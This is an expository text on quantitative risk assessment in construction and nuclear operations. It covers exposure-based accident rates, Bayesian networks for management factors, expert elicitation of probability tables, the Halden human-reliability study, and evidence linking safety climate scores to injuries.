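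Eight deaths are too few to be sure of that. Allowing for chance, the risk of death per hour on a mobile scaffold could be anywhere from about the same as on a ladder to five times as high. The estimate is more precise for all serious accidents, of which there were 245 on mobile scaffolds and 805 on ladders. The hourly risk of a serious accident is 1.6 times as high on a mobile scaffold as on a ladder, with a range of 1.4 to 1.9.

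Two doubts remain about the hours, and more accident data would not resolve either. People estimated their hours from memory, for one week, more than two years after the last accident in the data. If they overstated their time on ladders by about 60% relative to their time on scaffolds, the difference would disappear. Hours on ladders and scaffolds may also not be comparable, since workers may use scaffolds for higher or more awkward jobs.

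### From site conditions to management

For each hazard, the model uses a bow tie, a diagram with the accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards such as guardrails are marked on the paths between them. Researchers asked a further 300 to 400 workers exposed to each hazard how much of the time particular conditions were bad. People who worked on foot near vehicles said that 30% of the time nothing was in place to separate them from traffic.

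The shipping studies had no such background figure. If separation was missing in more than 30% of the vehicle accidents, an hour without it was more dangerous than an hour with it.

Analysts must still use judgment when several conditions affect one safeguard. The state of a scaffold floor, for example, depends on debris, gaps and overlapping planks, and the model estimates the probability of a bad floor as a weighted average of how often each condition is bad. Analysts choose the weights, and use equal ones if they have no basis for choosing others. If the three conditions are bad 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively, equal weights imply that clearing all the debris would make a bad floor about 17% less likely. With a weight of 0.6 for debris and 0.2 for each of the others, the reduction would be about 38%.

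Analysts account for management when they code the accidents. They classify each failed safeguard by the task that went wrong (providing, using, maintaining or monitoring it) and by which of I-Risk's eight management deliveries was inadequate. If a worker had the wrong tool because nobody supplied the right one, the codes are "provide" and "equipment". If the worker ignored guidelines on which tool to use, the codes are "use" and "procedures".

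In construction, 47% of the task failures were failures to provide the safeguard and 39% were failures to use it properly. Inadequate motivation and alertness made up 30% of the delivery failures, problems with plans and procedures 16%, problems with equipment 15%, problems with competence 11%, and a shortage of suitable staff 2%.

These percentages do not show how many accidents better management would prevent, because nobody surveyed how often motivation or staffing was poor on days without an accident. An inspector can see that a guardrail is missing but has to infer the motivation of the person who left it off. Lin adds that the coders were confused about how the deliveries related to the safeguards. Some thought "monitor" was a step toward maintenance, although the designers meant it to cover improvement.

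The risk calculation has no input for management factors such as the quality of supervision. A company can enter how often its guardrails are missing and get a new risk estimate. It can also select measures such as training, but Aneziris and colleagues found too little evidence on how effective these are, so they assumed a percentage for each type. A technical measure applied to hardware is assumed to cut the time a condition is bad by 80%, and a behavioral measure aimed at people by 40%. A condition that is bad 40% of the time would therefore be bad 8% of the time after the technical measure and 24% after the behavioral one.

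*Assessing Occupational Risk in the Netherlands* used a new survey from 2011 to rank the hazards by risk per hour within construction and four other sectors. According to RIVM, the online version of the model has been unavailable since 2021, mainly because the exposure data and software were out of date. RIVM still maintains the accident database.

### Three ways to include management

Other construction models do connect management to accidents, but they use different kinds of evidence. Leu and Chang (2015), in *Bayesian-Network-Based Fall Risk Evaluation of Steel Construction Projects by Fault Tree Transformation*, relied on experts. *A Bayesian Network Model for Reducing Accident Rates of Electrical and Mechanical Work* used a survey that included questions on safety climate. Špačková, Šejnoha and Straub (2013), in *Probabilistic assessment of tunnel construction performance based on data*,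 inferred the quality of a project's organization from the project's progress.

| Network | Nodes for management | Other nodes | Source of the probabilities | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel erection, Taiwan | Safety training, safety planning, safety management, management of the site environment | Unsafe behavior, equipment and surroundings; tasks; place of the fall | A fault tree and 22 experts | Probability of a fall |
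| Electrical and mechanical repair, Hong Kong | Safety climate factors | Personal experience | A survey of 155 practitioners | Number of accidents |
| Tunneling, Czech Republic | A single "human factor" | Ground, tunnel shape, construction method | Records of three tunnels, databases of collapses, the researchers' judgment | Excavation time, including long stoppages |

### Experts on falls from steel frames

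Leu and Chang began with a fault tree for falls from beams, columns and decks. They turned its events into the nodes of a Bayesian network and its logic gates into rules for calculating the conditional probability tables. An AND gate takes the lowest of its inputs, and an OR gate takes the highest. Experts then added arrows between events that the fault tree had treated as independent, and answered 136 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how strongly one node influences another. To apply the network, an assessor fills in a checklist for the site and judges how likely it is that each of the four management factors is poor.

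Leu and Chang tested the network on six building projects in Taiwan. Its ranking matched the ranking by safety inspection scores, except that two projects in adjacent positions were swapped. Only 6 of the 720 possible rankings would agree at least that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also cite a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, but this adds nothing if they applied it to the ranks, as their description suggests. Both lists contain the numbers 1 to 6, and the test result doesn't depend on which project has which number, so it would have shown no difference even if the network had ranked the projects in reverse.

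The larger problem is that the test compares the network's output with inspection scores rather than recorded falls. The input is an assessor's checklist, and the scores come from another inspection of the same site. Agreement shows that the network ranks the sites in the same order as the inspection, but not that workers fall more often at the sites it ranks as dangerous. The network's percentages are even less certain. The sites with the best and worst inspection scores, 86.22 and 82.00, had estimated fall risks of 46.2% and 86.4%. Because the experts scored influence and gave no frequencies, these percentages are better read as scores than as probabilities of a fall.

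Misuse of personal protective equipment was the most influential indirect cause in the network. Among the management factors, safety management ranked first and training second. Accident statistics support the finding about equipment, since about half of the accidents during steel assembly involved its misuse. The network's link from management to equipment misuse depends on the experts' scores, and the statistics do not show how often better management would have led a worker to hook on a safety belt.

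Data from accident reports can replace some of these scores. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* (Luo, Liu and Qiu, 2022) uses reports of falls to help set the probabilities of human and organizational factors. *Using Text Mining and Bayesian Network to Identify Key Risk Factors* (2024) applies automated text analysis to reports of metro construction accidents. Automation speeds up the reading, so analysts can include more cases, but the reports cover only accidents.

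### Workers on their safety climate

A survey can include people who have had no accident. The Hong Kong researchers used factor analysis to group related questions, then checked that the answers within each group were consistent. Consistency is a limited test, because workers who want to please their employer can give consistently favorable answers.

The same questionnaire supplied both the climate ratings and the accident numbers, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Suppose 10% of workers have had an accident and climate has no effect on accidents. If half of the injured workers rate the climate as poor afterward, compared with 30% of the others, then 16% of those who rate it as poor will have had an accident, against 7% of the rest. In a network built from these answers, poor climate would appear to double the risk. Measuring climate first and counting injuries later avoids this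 error. The order of measurement also matters in pooled studies of safety climate and injuries.

The researchers also calculated how improving one to nine factors at a time would affect accidents. Even with two states each, nine factors have 512 combinations, more than three times the number of people surveyed. Few respondents, if any, can have worked with all nine improved, so the estimate for that case depends heavily on how the network combines the factors' separate effects.

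### A tunnel's progress as evidence

Špačková and colleagues modeled a 480-meter Czech metro access tunnel with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same nodes for each of 96 five-meter segments. The "human factor" represents influences such as the quality of planning and the experience of the construction company. It is favorable, neutral or unfavorable, and stays the same for the whole tunnel. The researchers gave each state a starting probability of one-third. A favorable state shortens the average time per segment by 10% and halves the rate of failures, defined as events that stop work for more than 15 days. An unfavorable state lengthens the average time by 10% and doubles the failure rate.

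The estimated construction time was 177 days with a favorable human factor and 218 with an unfavorable one. Uncertainty about which applies accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the overall forecast, which had a mean of 197 days and a standard deviation of 38. After the researchers entered the progress over the first 150 meters, the mean fell to 190 days and the standard deviation to 28. This tunnel was one of three whose records they had analyzed, so the example demonstrates the method but is not an independent test.

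Progress is also weak evidence about management. With one construction method, a segment takes an average of 2.2 days, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A favorable and an unfavorable organization would differ by 0.44 days per segment. After 30 segments, or 150 meters, the average is still uncertain by about 0.3 days, so the two are hard to tell apart. The human factor node may also reflect causes other than management. If the rock is harder than its classification suggests, work slows down and the network assigns a higher probability to an unfavorable organization. Špačková and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the human factor can also represent uncertainty about which probability model is right.

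Failures are even harder to attribute. Czech records suggest 0.31 failures per kilometer of tunnel, almost 30 times the worldwide estimate of 0.011. In the network, the human factor can change the failure rate by at most a factor of four. The gap between the two estimates could come from geology, management or reporting. Reporting probably explains much of it, because the international databases included none of the Czech failures. Multiplying the assumed failure rate by five raises the standard deviation of the forecast from 38 to 73 days. Tunnel builders therefore need a complete count of failures in a defined set of tunnels before they can estimate how many failures better management would prevent.

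### Subcontracting as a node

None of the four management factors in the steel network represents the number of companies on a site. But a scaffolding firm may put up a guardrail, a roofer may take it down to bring in materials, and a painter from a third firm may then fall. If four firms use the same edge in turn, each has a 5% chance of leaving the guardrail off, and nobody checks between firms, the chance that at least one leaves it off is 19%. The risk rises with the number of firms even if all are equally careful, so separate climate surveys of each firm might not reveal a problem.

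A subcontracting node could point to a node for coordination between firms, which in turn affects whether safeguards are in place. *Bayesian Network Models for Evaluating the Impact of Safety Measures Compliance* uses survey data on top managers, safety staff, supervisors and workers. A site with four firms may have four sets of these people, and a network with one node for each role would have to average across the firms.

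Linking the subcontracting node directly to injuries would be misleading, because subcontractors may do more dangerous work. At the Dutch hourly rate, workers who spend 1,000 hours a year on roofs would have 23 fatal falls per 100,000 workers, and those who spend 100 hours would have 2.3. If the first group worked for a subcontractor and the second for the main contractor, subcontracting would appear to multiply the risk by ten, even though an hour on the roof was equally dangerous for both.

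Figures on firm size can mislead in the same way. *A Bayesian Model for real time safety management in construction sites* (2012) cites a study in which 91% of fatal falls happened on jobs that involved firms with fewer than nine employees. This indicates a higher hourly risk on those jobs only if they accounted for less than 91% of the hours spent on comparable work at height.

The Dutch exposure survey recorded company size and type of employment, but the model combined all workers into a national average. The model left out self-employed people unless they worked under someone else's authority, a serious gap in an industry with many small subcontractors. If accident records included the same details as the survey, analysts could compare the hourly risks of different groups of workers on the same kind of equipment. If subcontractors' workers accounted for half of the hours on mobile scaffolds,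 245 accidents would be enough to detect a risk 1.5 times as high as that of other workers. Showing that poor coordination caused the higher risk would also require a record of who was responsible for each guardrail, including on days when nobody fell.

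## How experts supply the probabilities, and how accurate they are

Few industries have data like the Dutch exposure survey, so most organizational models take at least some of their probabilities from experts. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite two reviews of published Bayesian networks. Of 69 networks for environmental risk, 18 relied on expert judgment alone and 41 combined it with data. Of 44 networks for ecosystem services, 13 relied on judgment alone and 23 combined it with data. In human reliability analysis (HRA), the estimation of human error probabilities, nearly all the networks were based solely on expert judgment, according to Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*.

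### The number of judgments

A conditional probability table needs one distribution for every combination of the parents' states. Suppose a node for maintenance quality has four parents (training, staffing, time pressure and supervision), and every node has five states from very low to very high. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Each needs five probabilities, but the fifth follows from the other four because they add up to 1. In general, with n parents,

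numbers needed = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s_child − 1)

where s is the number of states of each node. The maintenance node needs 2,500 numbers, and a fifth parent would raise this to 12,500.

Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero report in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* that six experts spent 12 hours together on a single table of 324 entries, for a network on software safety in the nuclear industry. The experts supplied 81 of the entries, and the analysts interpolated the rest. At 81 entries per 12 hours, supplying all 3,125 entries in the maintenance table (counting all five in each row) would take each of six experts more than 11 weeks of full-time work.

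The answers also become inconsistent. Engineers at a telecoms company filled in a 125-entry table by hand for the effectiveness of product testing, which depended on the quality of the testing staff and process. They repeatedly revised entries to make similar cases agree, but the revisions often made the table worse. None of the engineers believed that a better process would make testing less effective, yet for medium-quality staff the finished table gave "high" as the most likely effectiveness when the process was poor and only "medium" when it was good or very good.

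Some analysts shrink the model to fit the time available. In one case, researchers cut the parent nodes to two states each so that ten experts on pollinating insects could finish judging them. Podofillini and colleagues added intermediate nodes instead. Their network has eight factors that can lead a control room operator to take a wrong action. Connecting the factors directly to the output would require 1,296 distributions. Grouping four of them under "verification" and two under "benefit and damage" reduces the number to about 100. But this grouping assumes that the four verification factors affect the operator only through their combined effect, so none of them can matter more when, for example, time is short.

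### Shortcuts and what they assume

Fenton and colleagues' ranked nodes replace the table with a formula. Each state becomes an interval on a scale from 0 to 1, so "very low" runs from 0 to 0.2 and "low" from 0.2 to 0.4. The child's distribution is a bell curve centered on the weighted mean of the parents' values and cut off at 0 and 1. For product testing, the engineers gave staff a weight of 3 and process a weight of 1, and set the curve's variance to 0.01. These choices replaced all 125 entries. For the 324-entry table, the experts had to agree on five weights, a variance and the type of formula, which took 6 expert-hours instead of 72.

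With a weighted mean, a change in one parent moves the center by the same amount whatever the other parents are doing. Experts who think that one weak parent spoils the result can choose a weighted minimum instead:

weighted minimum = the smallest value, over all parents i, of (wᵢxᵢ + the sum of the other parents' values) / (wᵢ + n − 1)

Suppose training is very low (0.1), supervision is very high (0.9) and each has a weight of 4. The weighted mean is 0.5, or medium. The weighted minimum is (4 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.26, or low. With a variance of 0.01, the chance that the child is low or very low is 16% with the weighted mean and 92% with the weighted minimum. The experts make only a few choices, including the type of formula, which determines how the parents interact.

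Five equal steps between 0 and 1 are also too coarse to express an error probability of 1 in 1,000. Podofillini and colleagues therefore use ranked nodes to rate how strongly the circumstances push an operator toward the wrong action, from 0 (extremely strongly) to 4 (very weakly). They convert a rating i to an error probability of e^(−1.315i), where the constant 1.315 was estimated from operating events. Each step changes the probability by a factor of 3.7, so a modest misjudgment of the weights can have a large effect. They used 26 past events to help choose the formulas and weights, then compared the network's output with the same events, which they acknowledge is not a validation.

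Noisy-OR is an older shortcut for nodes with two states. It treats each cause as a separate chance to produce the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₀ is the chance of the effect when no listed cause is present, and the product includes only the causes that are present. An effect with ten parents needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. But the formula can't represent causes that reinforce each other. In the small Bayesian network for the forgotten valve, the error probability was 0.001 under good conditions, 0.003 with heavy workload, 0.004 with inadequate training and 0.024 with both. From the first three numbers, noisy-OR gives 0.006 for both together, a quarter of the value in the table. Using 0.006 lowers the overall probability that the valve stays closed from 0.003 to 0.0021.

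Interpolation starts from a few complete rows. In InterBeta, experts describe the child when every parent is at its best and when every parent is at its worst. The method fits a beta distribution to each of these rows and blends their two parameters to fill in the others:

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst), and the same for β

W is 1 for the best row and 0 for the worst. With four equally important parents, one at its worst and three at their best, W is 0.75. InterBeta's default distributions have means of 0.8 for the best row and 0.2 for the worst, so this row has a mean of 0.65. Each parent at its worst lowers the mean by 0.15, regardless of the others. If the analyst calculates W as a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one, a single parent at its worst makes W zero, and the row becomes as bad as the worst row.

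Functional interpolation requires more input from experts, who supply a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states. The maintenance node needs 16 such rows. Experts can use them to specify directly that poor training is especially harmful when time is short, and the method interpolates only the states in between. The number of rows still doubles with each additional parent.

### Rebuilding a known table

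One way to test a shortcut is to take a complete table, give the method only the inputs it needs, and see how much of the table it recovers. Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared five methods on two simple examples designed to include features that matter in human reliability, such as strong factors and interactions (factors whose effects depend on each other). The methods had trouble with interactions and with relationships that are more certain in some parts of the table than in others. Functional interpolation had the least trouble but needed the most judgments.

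A later comparison, *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025), included InterBeta, which was not among the five. It used 34 tables that experts had filled in for networks on bees, household food security and polar bears, as well as simulated tables. The results below are for the largest expert table, which describes ice conditions for polar bears and has 288 entries. The divergence is zero when the rebuilt probabilities match the originals exactly and grows as they depart from them.

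| Method | Numbers the experts supply | Rows with the correct most likely state | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% | 0.23 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each parent | 11 | 76% | 0.13 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each row | 78 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 63% | 0.25 |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% | 0.35 |

Adding three numbers, one for each parent, cut InterBeta's error by nearly half. Functional interpolation again did better than ranked nodes, but InterBeta, with only eight numbers, did slightly better than both.

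These scores are close to a best case because Blomaard and colleagues had a computer search for the inputs that made each method best fit the known table. An expert who has never seen the table would choose worse inputs. The original tables are also opinions. Eight people agreed on the polar bear tables by passing around a spreadsheet, so a perfect score would mean only that the method had reproduced their views.

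Both measures of accuracy are too lenient for accident models. When noisy-OR rebuilds the valve table, it gets the most likely state right in every row, because the valve is probably open in all of them. The mean divergence is only 0.004, far better than any method achieved on the ice table. Yet its estimate of the error probability under the worst conditions is off by a factor of four. A better test for a safety model would compare the ratios of the small probabilities.

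### Questioning a panel

Structured expert elicitation aims to improve the judgments themselves. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The analyst then combines the final answers, usually with equal weights. Repeated rounds brought the estimates of the six experts behind the ship collision network closer together, but experts can also converge on a wrong number.

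The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) includes open discussion but keeps the estimates private. Each expert studies the question and gives a first estimate alone. The group then meets to share evidence and reasons, each expert privately revises the estimate, and the analyst combines the results mathematically. This lets an expert with relevant evidence change other people's minds and makes it harder for a senior colleague to dictate the number. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies more on the group. A facilitator leads the discussion before anyone gives an estimate, then tries to bring the experts to agreement.

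None of these procedures reduces the number of questions experts must answer. Drury and colleagues quote British government guidance that formal elicitation is "costly in time and resource", and that analysts should first use quicker methods to find out which quantities need it. Ten experts answered 32 questions for the bee network, and five answered 48 for the network on food security. With that many questions, a panel could give the best and worst rows of a few organizational nodes, but it couldn't fill in 625 rows.

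Experts find it easier to compare probabilities than to estimate them directly. De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, studied the risk that a spacecraft explodes during a controlled return to Earth. In their method, each expert picks the basic event whose probability they feel most confident about, gives a range for it, and then says whether each other event is moderately, strongly or absolutely more or less likely. The researchers convert these words to numbers on a scale where an event "absolutely" less likely than one with an average probability of 50% would get about 5%. This range of roughly ten to one is narrow for a fault tree, where one basic event may be a thousand times as likely as another.

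### Weighting experts by their record

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts before combining their answers. Along with the questions of interest, the analyst asks calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values that the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

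The model gives each expert a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if the stated probabilities were accurate. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. The true value falls inside the first expert's range nine times. It falls inside the second expert's range five times, below it three times and above it twice. If the true values inside the ranges are spread fairly evenly around the experts' middle values, the calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.014. Even if the second expert has twice the information score because of narrower ranges, that expert gets only 4% of the total weight, compared with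 50% under equal weighting.

This can remove an overconfident expert's influence, but the weights also depend on luck. Even if an expert's probabilities are exactly right, the calibration score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts with equally narrow ranges would therefore have about a 20% chance of receiving weights that differ by a factor of five or more.

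Researchers disagree about whether performance weights improve accuracy enough to justify this noise. A fair test must judge the weights on questions that were not used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time from past panels, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did not reliably beat equal weights. Defenders of Cooke's method replied that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

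Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, for 33 panels held since 2006. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33, as measured by calibration multiplied by information. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, which carried about twice as much information, but their calibration on the held-out questions was worse. A decision-maker who wants a narrow range may therefore prefer performance weights, while one who mainly fears a surprise has a reason to prefer equal weights. For the bee network, the experts' calibration scores did not differ significantly, and the researchers weighted the experts equally.

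### Control room crews as a test

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports a harder test, in which nuclear analysts predicted how often real crews would fail at specific tasks. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents in a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams from regulators, industry and research bodies produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures, using methods such as SPAR-H, the system of multipliers for stress, fatigue and work processes. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analyzed their performance did not see the predictions.

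Two kinds of accident each had a simple and a complex version. In one, a tube broke in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's water to the water that drives the turbine. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", releasing hot water from the reactor circuit and pumping in cold. The table lists ten of the tasks. Most had a time limit, so a crew could fail one and still bring the plant to safety later.

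| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, complex version | 7 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the broken steam generator, complex version | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce reactor pressure, complex version | 2 of 14 |
| Reduce reactor pressure, simple version | 1 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the broken steam generator, simple version | 1 of 14 |
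| Cool the reactor circuit, simple version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor circuit, complex version | 0 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, simple version | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed before core damage, after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 |

The analyses differed widely even though every team had the same detailed description of the plant and the tasks. Even without the highest and lowest predictions, those for a typical steam generator task spanned two orders of magnitude, and those for the water supply tasks spanned about one. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later review, describes the overall spread as close to three orders of magnitude and says that the depth of an analysis depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience.

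Many analyses were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. A team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico used ASEP, a simplified method that its developer expected to err on the side of caution. The team estimated a probability of 0.025 that a crew would miss the leaking relief valve. All seven crews missed it, which would have had a chance of about 6 in a trillion if the estimate had been right. The team had assumed that diagnosis ended once a crew began following the emergency procedures, but crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they worked through the steps.

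The study is much less informative about easy tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any prediction fits the result. This matters for PRA because many of the human errors in a fault tree have probabilities of 0.01 or less.

No method was best throughout, and none was consistently optimistic or cautious. Methods based on performance shaping factors worked better for carrying out actions than for making decisions. SPAR-H's arithmetic was easy to follow, but it was often unclear why analysts chose a particular multiplier. ATHEANA and MERMOS, in which analysts write out the ways a crew might fail, produced richer accounts that often predicted what crews did. Their probabilities were not reliably better, because analysts again had to use judgment to turn the accounts into numbers.

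All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed met the second, although most analysts had followed the usual practice of assuming dependence, meaning that a first failure makes a second more likely. Under SPAR-H's rule for high dependence, the second failure would have a probability of at least 0.5, so the chance of all seven crews recovering would be below 1%. Low dependence would fit the result well. The NRC concluded that analysts should consider what new information reaches a crew after its first mistake, as well as whether the same people are in the same room.

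A smaller follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, had several teams use the same method so that researchers could separate the method's effect from the analyst's. It also looked at what analysts learn by visiting the plant. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) is part of a four-paper series on both studies.

The predictions and cr 's results in the Halden study don't show how management affects errors, because all 14 crews came from the same plant, with the same employer, procedures and training program. The crews still varied a great deal in leadership, communication and sense of urgency, and these differences helped determine which crews succeeded, but most of the methods assume an average crew. Researchers could test an organizational factor in the same way only with crews from many plants that differ in management, all working through the same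 scenarios.

### Judgments about safety culture

Experts can be scored on many quantities near the bottom of an organizational model. A fatigue specialist can predict how long officers on a 6–6 watch pattern will sleep, and researchers can check the prediction within weeks using wrist motion sensors. An engineer can predict the number of leaks on a group of platforms next year. But hardly any panel has been scored on how much the probability of a major accident changes when safety culture falls from average to poor, because almost nobody knows the answer.

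One reason is that major accidents are rare. Suppose a plant with an average culture has one every 1,000 years, and a plant with a poor culture has three in the same period. To detect this difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 7,800 plant-years of records for each group, or 78 years from 100 plants of each kind. For accidents ten times rarer, they would need ten times as much data. They would also have to rate every plant's culture before the accidents happened and allow for other differences, such as older equipment at the badly run plants.

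The question is also vague, because "poor" might mean a plant in the worst tenth of the industry or one that breaks the regulator's minimum requirements. An F in BORA has the same two meanings. Two experts who agree about every real plant could give very different probabilities because they imagine different plants when they read "poor". A calibration question about poor plants can't have a known answer until someone defines the word in a way that an inspector could check.

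Analysts can still use Cooke's model to weight the experts on a safety culture panel, but they must base the weights on questions about other subjects. This assumes that an expert who gives accurate ranges for pump failures or hours of sleep will also do so for the effects of management. Calibration may partly carry over, since someone who has learned to give wide enough ranges on one subject may do so on another, but this doesn't mean the expert knows how much culture matters.

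An error in such a judgment can dominate the final estimate. French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, describe a system with seven safety barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, all seven fail together one time in 10 million, but French and colleagues warn that human behavior often links such barriers. Suppose the organization is in a bad state 1% of the time, and each barrier then fails half the time. All seven now fail together about one time in 13,000, almost 800 times as often. If the bad state occurs 0.1% of the time instead, they fail together about one time in 130,000. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how often the organization is in a bad state and how much that weakens the barriers, and nobody can score either judgment.

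### Ranking remedies

Defenders of organizational models reply that a company can use them to choose between remedies even if the absolute probabilities are wrong. French and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of human reliability analysis. A "summative" analysis estimates the probability of failure, for example to decide whether to license a plant. A "formative" one roughly ranks the possible errors so that designers and managers can reduce them. French and colleagues consider the quantitative methods too poor for summative use but see considerable value in formative use. Gran and colleagues' evaluation of Risk_OMT, the Norwegian leak model, also supported using it to rank measures.

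The argument is sound if an analyst's estimates share the same error. An analyst who overestimates every effect by a factor of ten will still rank the remedies correctly. In the Halden study, however, the same analysis could give one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another, so its errors did not cancel. The Mexican team gave a failure probability of 0.025 both to the task that all seven crews failed and to one that 2 of 14 failed. In the complex version, analysts in general also tended to rate the second bleed and feed deadline as harder to meet than the first, although seven of ten crews missed the first and none missed the second.

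The spread between the analyses gives a rough idea of how often a ranking of remedies would be wrong. The calculation below assumes that an analyst's errors for two remedies are independent and as large as the differences between teams in the Halden study.

| How much larger the better remedy's effect really is | Chance of the wrong order if predictions span one order of magnitude | Chance if they span two |
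|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 40% |
| 3 times | 21% | 34% |
| 10 times | 4% | 20% |

A single analysis can thus usually tell a very effective remedy from a weak one, but it is little better than a coin toss at ranking two remedies whose effects differ by a factor of two. Averaging 14 analyses on a logarithmic scale would reduce the 30% and 40% in the first row to about 3% and 17%. This may explain why the predictions as a group put the four hardest steam generator tasks in the right order, although individual teams often did not. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that most teams share, such as the one about the second deadline.

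Remedies are harder to rank when one is technical and the other organizational. In the emergency cooling system with two pumps and a valve, a second check that catches half of the valve errors would lower the failure probability by 0.0015. Ensuring good maintenance at all times would lower it by 0.0012, because it would nearly eliminate double pump failures. The second check therefore ranks first, but this order depends on the estimate that a pump fails 11% of the time under poor maintenance. If the true figure is above about 12.3%, and the average for a single pump is still 2%, better maintenance prevents more failures. The plant's records of single pump failures would look the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on an expert's guess about how often pumps fail under poor maintenance.

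A company can check for this by repeating the ranking with different values from the experts' ranges and counting how often each remedy comes first. If the order stays the same despite large changes, as it did for design review and thicker steel on offshore platforms, the absolute values hardly matter. When small adjustments change the order, as they do for the valve and the pumps, both remedies are worth considering, but the model hasn't shown which is better. The ranking also doesn't show whether the plant would be safe enough afterward, which a regulator has to decide.

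## Whether measured management quality and safety culture predict accidents

Nobody can check experts' estimates of how much a poor safety culture raises the risk of a major accident, but researchers can measure culture at many workplaces and count the accidents there. A survey or audit is useful in a risk model only if it measures what it is meant to measure and its score predicts accidents. For a company to use the model to choose remedies, improving the organization must also prevent accidents. A measure can meet one of these conditions but not another.

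### What a survey captures

The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) reviews how the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office assesses its own culture. It draws on a theory that culture has three levels: visible signs such as who gets promoted, stated values, and shared assumptions. Questionnaires have the most trouble with shared assumptions, because staff take them so much for granted that they cannot readily put them into words. The National Academies conclude that surveys show culture only at the surface and at one moment, and that their main value is in starting conversations. Risk analysts need the survey scores, but *Safety Culture* repeats an earlier verdict that the scores are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change".

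The office's first survey, in 2022, measured general workplace norms, so using it to rate safety culture required a large inference. The second survey asked directly about safety, and officials concluded that employees feel free to speak up without fear of retribution. But only 37% of employees responded. If 80% of respondents had said they felt free to speak up, the share among all employees could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. People who fear retribution may also be the least likely to respond.

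A safety climate survey can also measure things other than safety climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, had four judges compare 29 questionnaires with a standard definition of safety climate as employees' perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. In the studies that related climate to past injuries, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the questions, on average, measured something else, most often the danger of the job itself. A roofer who truthfully answers that roofs are dangerous then lowers the employer's climate score, however well the employer manages safety. Such questions also strengthened the correlation with past injuries, so they can make a questionnaire look more accurate even though they don't measure safety climate.

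### Climate scores and injuries

Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show that safety climate is linked to safety performance. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since found a negative correlation, meaning that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, in *Workplace Safety* (2009), drew on 90 published studies, most of which measured climate and accidents at about the same time. Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterward.

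| Meta-analysis | Climate measure | Samples | Size | Correlation with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' views | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups' shared views | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals' views, after injuries | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups' shared views, after injuries | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
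| Beus and colleagues | Groups' shared views, before injuries | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 |

The correlations are stronger for groups than for individual workers, probably in part because who gets hurt in a given year is largely a matter of luck, and some of that luck averages out over a group.

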